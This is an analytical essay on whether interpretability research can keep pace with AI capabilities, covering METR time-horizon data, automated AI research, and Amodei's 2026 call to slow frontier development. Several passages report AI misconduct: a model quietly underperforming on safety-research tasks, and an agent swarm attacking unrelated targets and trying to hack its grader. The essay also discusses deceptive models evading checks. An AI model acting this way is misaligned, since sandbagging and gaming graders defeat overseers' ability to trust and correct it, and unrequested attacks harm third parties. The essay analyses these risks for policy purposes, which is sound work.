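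Private investors moved faster. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Anthropic contributed only $1 million, or 2%, of the 2025 round, though this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. The article also relays that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in 2026. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

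On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using their own platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. They will have access to signals from inside the models during training, which outsiders rarely get. The arrangement is at least a step towards what Amodei asked of OpenAI in 2025, which was to invest more in interpretability.

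### Can AI systems do enough of the work?

Researchers already rely on AI to label features, because nobody could read the examples for millions of them. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was also trying to automate the search for circuits. But according to DARPA, interpretability methods "do not currently scale", because too much of the analysis needs an expert.

Suppose AI took over a share *a* of the work and did it instantly. The rest would take people as long as before, so research would go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Going 1.25 times as fast would require automating 20% of the work, and going five times as fast would require automating 80%. These shares are minimums, since automated work also takes time and people have to check it.

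Checking explanations may be the hardest part of interpretability research to automate. DARPA warns that automatic explanations could become fluent but unfaithful, and lead people to trust models too much. Greenblatt and two colleagues had a similar problem when they investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. He wrote in August that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). If checking an AI's explanation takes a person a quarter as long as producing one by hand, automating everything else would make research only four times faster.

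The AI researcher may also be unreliable on purpose. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they looked like safety research, and it didn't tell anyone. Anthropic recognised this danger in *Putting up Bumpers*. If the models that automate safety research are misaligned, people will at best distrust them and lose their help, and at worst trust them and miss the sabotage. Developers could reduce the risk by testing AI researchers on models with planted flaws, where people already know the right answer. This wouldn't catch a model that worked honestly only on problems it recognised as tests.

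AI also speeds up capabilities research. By June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and a more powerful related model, Mythos, to automate much of their work on frontier models, according to Transformer. If interpretability needed eight more years and powerful AI needed two, making both four times faster would cut interpretability's time to two years and powerful AI's to six months. The gap would shrink from six years to a year and a half, but powerful AI would still come first. For interpretability to come first, automation would have to speed it up more than four times as much as capabilities.

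Automation could greatly narrow the gap between interpretability and capabilities, but it probably won't close it unless developers give interpretability a larger share of their AI labour. That wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough, though it would mean using their best models less for capabilities research.

### Does calling AI unstoppable help make it so?

Suppose five companies would each pause if they expected the other four to do so. Pausing together and carrying on together would both be stable, and a prominent chief executive who calls progress inexorable makes carrying on more likely. That belief is also convenient for someone who runs an AI company, although that doesn't make it false.

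Amodei could reply that the pressure exists whatever he says about it. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and influence, and its competitors would continue. That is a fair description of what happens without coordination, but it doesn't show that coordination is impossible. Transformer reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Amodei later supported slowing as well, and both positions assume that slowing is possible.

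### Does interpretability make AI more powerful?

Interpretability has improved models before, as the examples from Potts show. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines one of them, the use of induction heads in designing a language model called H3. It concludes that H3 probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, because it seems unlikely to become the best available design. The post still treats the example as proof that interpretability research can advance capabilities, and argues that most good interpretability research should not be published. That advice is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, which depends on companies and universities building on one another's work.

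A commenter on *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* replies that interpretability isn't especially likely to increase capabilities. On this view, researchers should hold back a finding if they have a specific reason to think it dangerous, but they don't need a general policy of secrecy. This seems right for most work on detecting faults, since a probe for deception, for example, doesn't obviously help anyone train a stronger model.

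The reply is less convincing for interpretability during training. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations with this approach, which makes the model safer but also more useful, and so easier to sell. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of the company's leaders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, agree that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. They argue that researchers have to explore every possible path to control because AI is advancing so fast. But this work might widen the lag that they cite to justify it. Whether a technique is worth pursuing depends on how much it advances interpretability and how much it advances capabilities, so researchers should estimate both for each technique.

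### Can safety research become an excuse?

A company that visibly invests in understanding its models may find it easier to defend building bigger ones. OpenAI's new arrangement with outside evaluators shows why this worries critics. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them employee-level access. In November, Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, judged that the agreements fell short of this and that Goodfire's terms were the vaguest, because nobody had defined its "deep access". Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

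But contract work can still make models safer, even if a company pays for it partly to improve its reputation. thezvi is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. The objection is strongest where findings can't affect what a company does next. OpenAI could largely answer it by announcing in advance which findings would make it stop a training run.

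### Can money hurry the science?

A field that lacks the right ideas may not get them sooner by hiring more researchers. If, for illustration, the pace of research grew with the square root of the number of researchers, going 1.25 times as fast would take about 1.6 times as many people, and going five times as fast would take 25 times as many. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from complete reverse-engineering even though they had money and talented staff.

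Potts discusses an even more pessimistic possibility, that as models grow more complicated, accurate explanations of them become too complicated to be useful to people. He answers that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. He also points out that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, which makes him reluctant to dismiss any field. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't show how long success will take. The Federation of American Scientists likewise concedes that research is never guaranteed to succeed and defends the spending by its possible benefits.

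Money probably helps with some parts of the problem more than others. Researchers can buy more experiments, larger tests of existing tools and more models with planted flaws, but not a theory of how a model's aims change as it gets smarter. The case for more funding is therefore stronger for Anthropic's goal of detecting most problems than for the full MRI.

### If understanding doesn't arrive in time

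*Putting up Bumpers*, a post by a researcher at Anthropic, assumes that developers are unlikely to understand alignment adequately before they start to depend on early AGI systems, and even less likely to know that they have succeeded. It proposes that developers instead catch and correct their mistakes, as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter.

Developers would train a model, then audit it at several stages with interpretability tools, behavioural tests and other methods. If a check found signs of misalignment, they would look for an approximate cause, rewind the training, change something and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and return to training if new warning signs appeared. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why alignment looked intractable.

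None of the checks would be reliable enough by itself, but the author expects about half a dozen good ones to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system. If six checks each missed half of all dangerous models, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss one in 64. Interpretability matters to the plan because it may catch dangerous models that behavioural tests miss.

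Repeating the cycle would weaken the checks, just as it would weaken Amodei's scan. According to the post's estimate, developers with excellent, varied checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks, even a few attempts could be too many.

Part of the author's confidence depended on the models of 2025. The author argues that a deceptive model would have great difficulty hiding its intentions from every check, partly because it couldn't do much more unwritten reasoning than the models of the time. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than those models were. The author also says that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment", which is harder to say after the break-ins of 2026. But developers now have tools for reading activations that didn't exist when the author wrote.

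The plan is meant for systems about as capable as human experts. The author expects it to start failing once models are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and hopes that by then earlier systems will be able to automate much of the safety research. Even before that point, developers might find that aligning a model takes a huge amount of computing power and many restarts. The author concedes that the plan would then work only if competition and regulation gave them enough time.

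## Capability growth since 2025 and the proposal to slow it

How much time developers get depends on how fast capabilities grow. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The latest are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found in November that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that multiplies it by about ten each year. In March 2025, a month before Amodei published his essay on interpretability, the best models managed tasks of about an hour. Public models now manage up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

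### What the time horizon measures

The hours refer to how long a skilled person needs for the task. The AI itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the ones who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

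chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. The model would then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Someone who needed 80% reliability could trust it with two hours of work, not eight.

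METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. The human testers start without any background, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers.

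He is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of a professional's 27-hour projects, but the objection is weaker against the growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice too high, but the doubling time would be the same. It would change only if the testers lagged professionals by more on long tasks than on short ones.

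Long tasks are also a problem because METR had few of them. In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so it needed new ones.

New tasks change the measurements, as METR had found when it updated its first set in January. METR (2026) rescored the same models, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

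The November update changed the tasks again, adding some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The one hour of March 2025 and the 27 hours of November 2026 were therefore measured on different sets of tasks. Treating them as one series would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, but the gap between that and 3.6 months isn't evidence of a slowdown.

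### Weaker results on judgement and on real research

In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

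A lot of interpretability work can't be checked conclusively by a program. For example, no program can determine with certainty whether "deception" is the right label for a feature, or whether a translated activation describes what the model was planning. Tenfold growth on checkable tasks could therefore speed up capabilities research much more than interpretability.

The horizon also looks shorter inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help.

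| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents that complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

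Still, the same table shows fast growth. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have almost quadrupled. Naam has a good case that capability is much lower on messy work and some evidence that growth is slower, but no evidence that it has stalled. Results also vary by job. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

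### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that helps build better AI could keep speeding up its own progress, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking for signs of this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI.

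The doubling is the judgement of METR, an independent group that saw a lot of evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter and cannot reproduce METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it.

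Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported a much higher figure, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but both figures could be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

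People still run the process for now. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also found no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

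### Has the 2026-to-2027 date held?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that powerful AI could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. As of December 2026, models fit his description in some fields. Kinniment and colleagues found that they usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But Amodei described a "country of geniuses" at expert level across most fields, and models still design evaluations that nobody wants and fail at half of the tasks that take an expert an afternoon.

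Powerful AI by the end of 2027 remains plausible. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation possible by the end of the year. That assumes the trend continues, and Naam would say it confuses assistance with replacement. Amodei's "as soon as" gives only the earliest date, so powerful AI in 2028 wouldn't refute him. So far, capabilities have kept closer to his schedule than interpretability has.

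### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two developments convinced him.

One was recursive self-improvement, which he thinks had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He worries that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR's later findings broadly support him, although METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025 and suggests that causes other than AI mattered a lot at first.

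The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded it. The damage was small. Amodei fears that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own, since other developers had milder incidents.

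He doesn't show how he arrived at 6 to 12 months. If METR's trend continued, models would be able to complete tasks three to ten times as long by then, but nobody knows where "take over the internet" falls on that scale. He also argues that capabilities were growing quickly while developers had no comparable evidence that misalignment was shrinking, and this part of his argument doesn't depend on a date.

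His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
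3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because a promise to go slowly is worth little if nobody can tell whether a company is keeping it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress.

### What the extra time would be for

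Amodei still thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense at the time. Models couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people much, so trying to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

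The point is reasonable for agents, since nobody could have learned how swarms behave from models that couldn't form them, but it is less convincing for interpretability. Researchers demonstrated superposition in networks with two dimensions and developed sparse autoencoders on a tiny language model, and both carried over to commercial models. Slower capability growth in 2023 would have given this research more time while the gap between interpretability and capabilities was smaller.

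This reasoning could also justify postponing a slowdown forever, because next year's models will always be more informative to study than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem by saying that the time to slow down is now, but he gives no general rule for recognising when to start.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Amodei thought a slowdown was nearly impossible without compelling evidence of danger. He now thinks a slowdown is necessary and at least worth attempting, and the Hugging Face break-in is a large part of his evidence.

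The purpose of the extra time has also broadened. In 2025 he wanted to use a lead over China to work on interpretability. In the September essay he asks for time so that "risk prevention", which includes interpretability, can keep up. In both cases he argues that AI capabilities are growing too fast for safety work to catch up.

Amodei still expects enormous benefits from AI, still wants export controls on chips and still rejects a halt. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

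### Anthropic's steps in November

The follow-up outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. It also announces voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company is delaying pre-training, the first stage of a new model's training, by at least six weeks. It has moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build stronger ones.

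The two-week wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Its effect depends on how often new models appear. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If that means a new model about every six weeks, and if all work stopped during the wait, each round would take eight weeks, a third longer. The slowdown will be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The wait also gives staff two weeks to examine a model before researchers use it to develop its successor.

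None of these steps depends on an interpretability result. Anthropic has expressed them in weeks, days and numbers of people, so the delay can end even if nobody has learned to detect deception. Amodei writes that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and on whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". But he doesn't set a threshold for this, and there is none in the three steps or the five elements. Embedded evaluators could use interpretability tools, as Goodfire plans to do at OpenAI, without any particular finding obliging the company to stop.

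Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning level for the speed of automated research, which is triggered by capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning level. Even a well-informed outsider therefore finds it hard to tell whether the level has been crossed.

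### How much slower would AI have to go?

Suppose interpretability needs *I* years to mature and powerful AI is *C* years away at the current pace. If capability growth slows by a factor *k*, powerful AI takes *kC* years, so interpretability finishes first only if

*k* ≥ *I*/*C*.

Amodei's 2025 dates give the following range.

| Case, counting from 2025 | Slowdown needed | Extra time needed | Share of it that six weeks provides |
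|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability needs 5 years, powerful AI is 2 years away | 2.5 times | 3 years | about 4% |
| Interpretability needs 10 years, powerful AI is 1 year away | 10 times | 9 years | about 1% |

A six-week delay is tiny on this scale. On METR's trend, it would mean having a model with a 27-hour horizon instead of a 35-hour one. Even the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, or a lead of that length over China, would be too short to develop a full MRI.

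The numbers haven't improved since. Counting from the start of 2027, an MRI due between 2030 and 2035 is three to eight years away. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, capability growth would have to slow by a factor of three to eight for the two to arrive together. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before October 2025, halving its pace would only return it to the speed it was moving when Amodei first said interpretability was behind.

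The calculation also assumes that slowing capabilities leaves interpretability alone, which may be wrong. Interpretability researchers rely on AI assistants, and slower progress would mean waiting longer for better ones. Let *w* be the number of years, out of *I*, that interpretability researchers would spend waiting for such assistants. The slowdown stretches that wait to *kw*, and the condition becomes

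*k* ≥ (*I* − *w*)/(*C* − *w*).

With *I* = 5 and *C* = 2, waiting half a year raises the necessary slowdown from 2.5 times to 3 times, and waiting a full year raises it to 4 times. If *w* reaches 2, no slowdown is enough, because researchers then need help that only powerful AI can give. Someone who thinks only AI can finish interpretability should therefore expect little from pacing. Amodei's gold mine comparison, however, implies that *w* is small, because existing models are worth years of study. The shift in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's research towards tools that work on current models fits his view somewhat better.

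All this applies to the full MRI. For the more modest goal of detecting most problems, the shortfall may be a year or two, in which case the kind of delay Amodei proposes could matter a great deal. A six-week delay still wouldn't be enough, but he presents Anthropic's measures as first steps.

### How other companies and governments responded

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call to slow down, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and could sell more if the industry grew faster.

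thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI, besides promising outside evaluators access, has suggested measuring pace by the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. The number is easy to compute and hard to dispute. But it describes the model before reinforcement learning, and much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. A company could hold its base models' perplexity steady and still release much more capable agents.

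OpenAI wants a law requiring laboratories to report signs of recursive self-improvement, and says that its own reports don't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. It reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with most of the increase after the Hugging Face incident. It still aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. These positions are compatible if safety work grows fast enough, but nobody can yet measure whether it does.

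Trump's opposition hasn't ruled out every part of the plan. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either trains its models. Amodei wants the US to pursue cooperation with China while maintaining its chip export restrictions, so China would be negotiating over speed with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

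### Suspicions about motive

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself) for talking about risk. Pacing could be a form of regulatory capture, because a limit on everyone's speed preserves the lead of whoever is in front. Amodei says openly that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic also went public in November, between METR's two reports, so it had reason to impress investors as well as reassure the public.

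But the details don't fit this suspicion well. In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it shouldn't protect companies from being sued. A company that only wanted convenient rules would ask for the opposite. A delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself also puts it at some disadvantage, even if six weeks isn't much. The redactions are harder to judge, because the same pages would be blacked out whether the aim was to protect commercial secrets or to avoid helping others accelerate.

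### Why pacing doesn't satisfy people who want a halt

The blogger thezvi, who is sympathetic to a halt, agrees with much of the legislation but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain companies, since a determined one could write a report that satisfies the law and reveals little. The evaluators also aren't getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

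A deeper disagreement is about whether slowing down would reduce the risk. It would if developers can make AI safe through careful work, because they would have more time to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers are missing a theory of how a model's aims change as it becomes smarter. If they are right, slowing down would only delay the danger, unless somebody found the theory in the extra time.

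thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is a good one because it separates his reasons. His worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply if they stopped too, which would leave the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover that he was wrong in time to keep his promise to stop.
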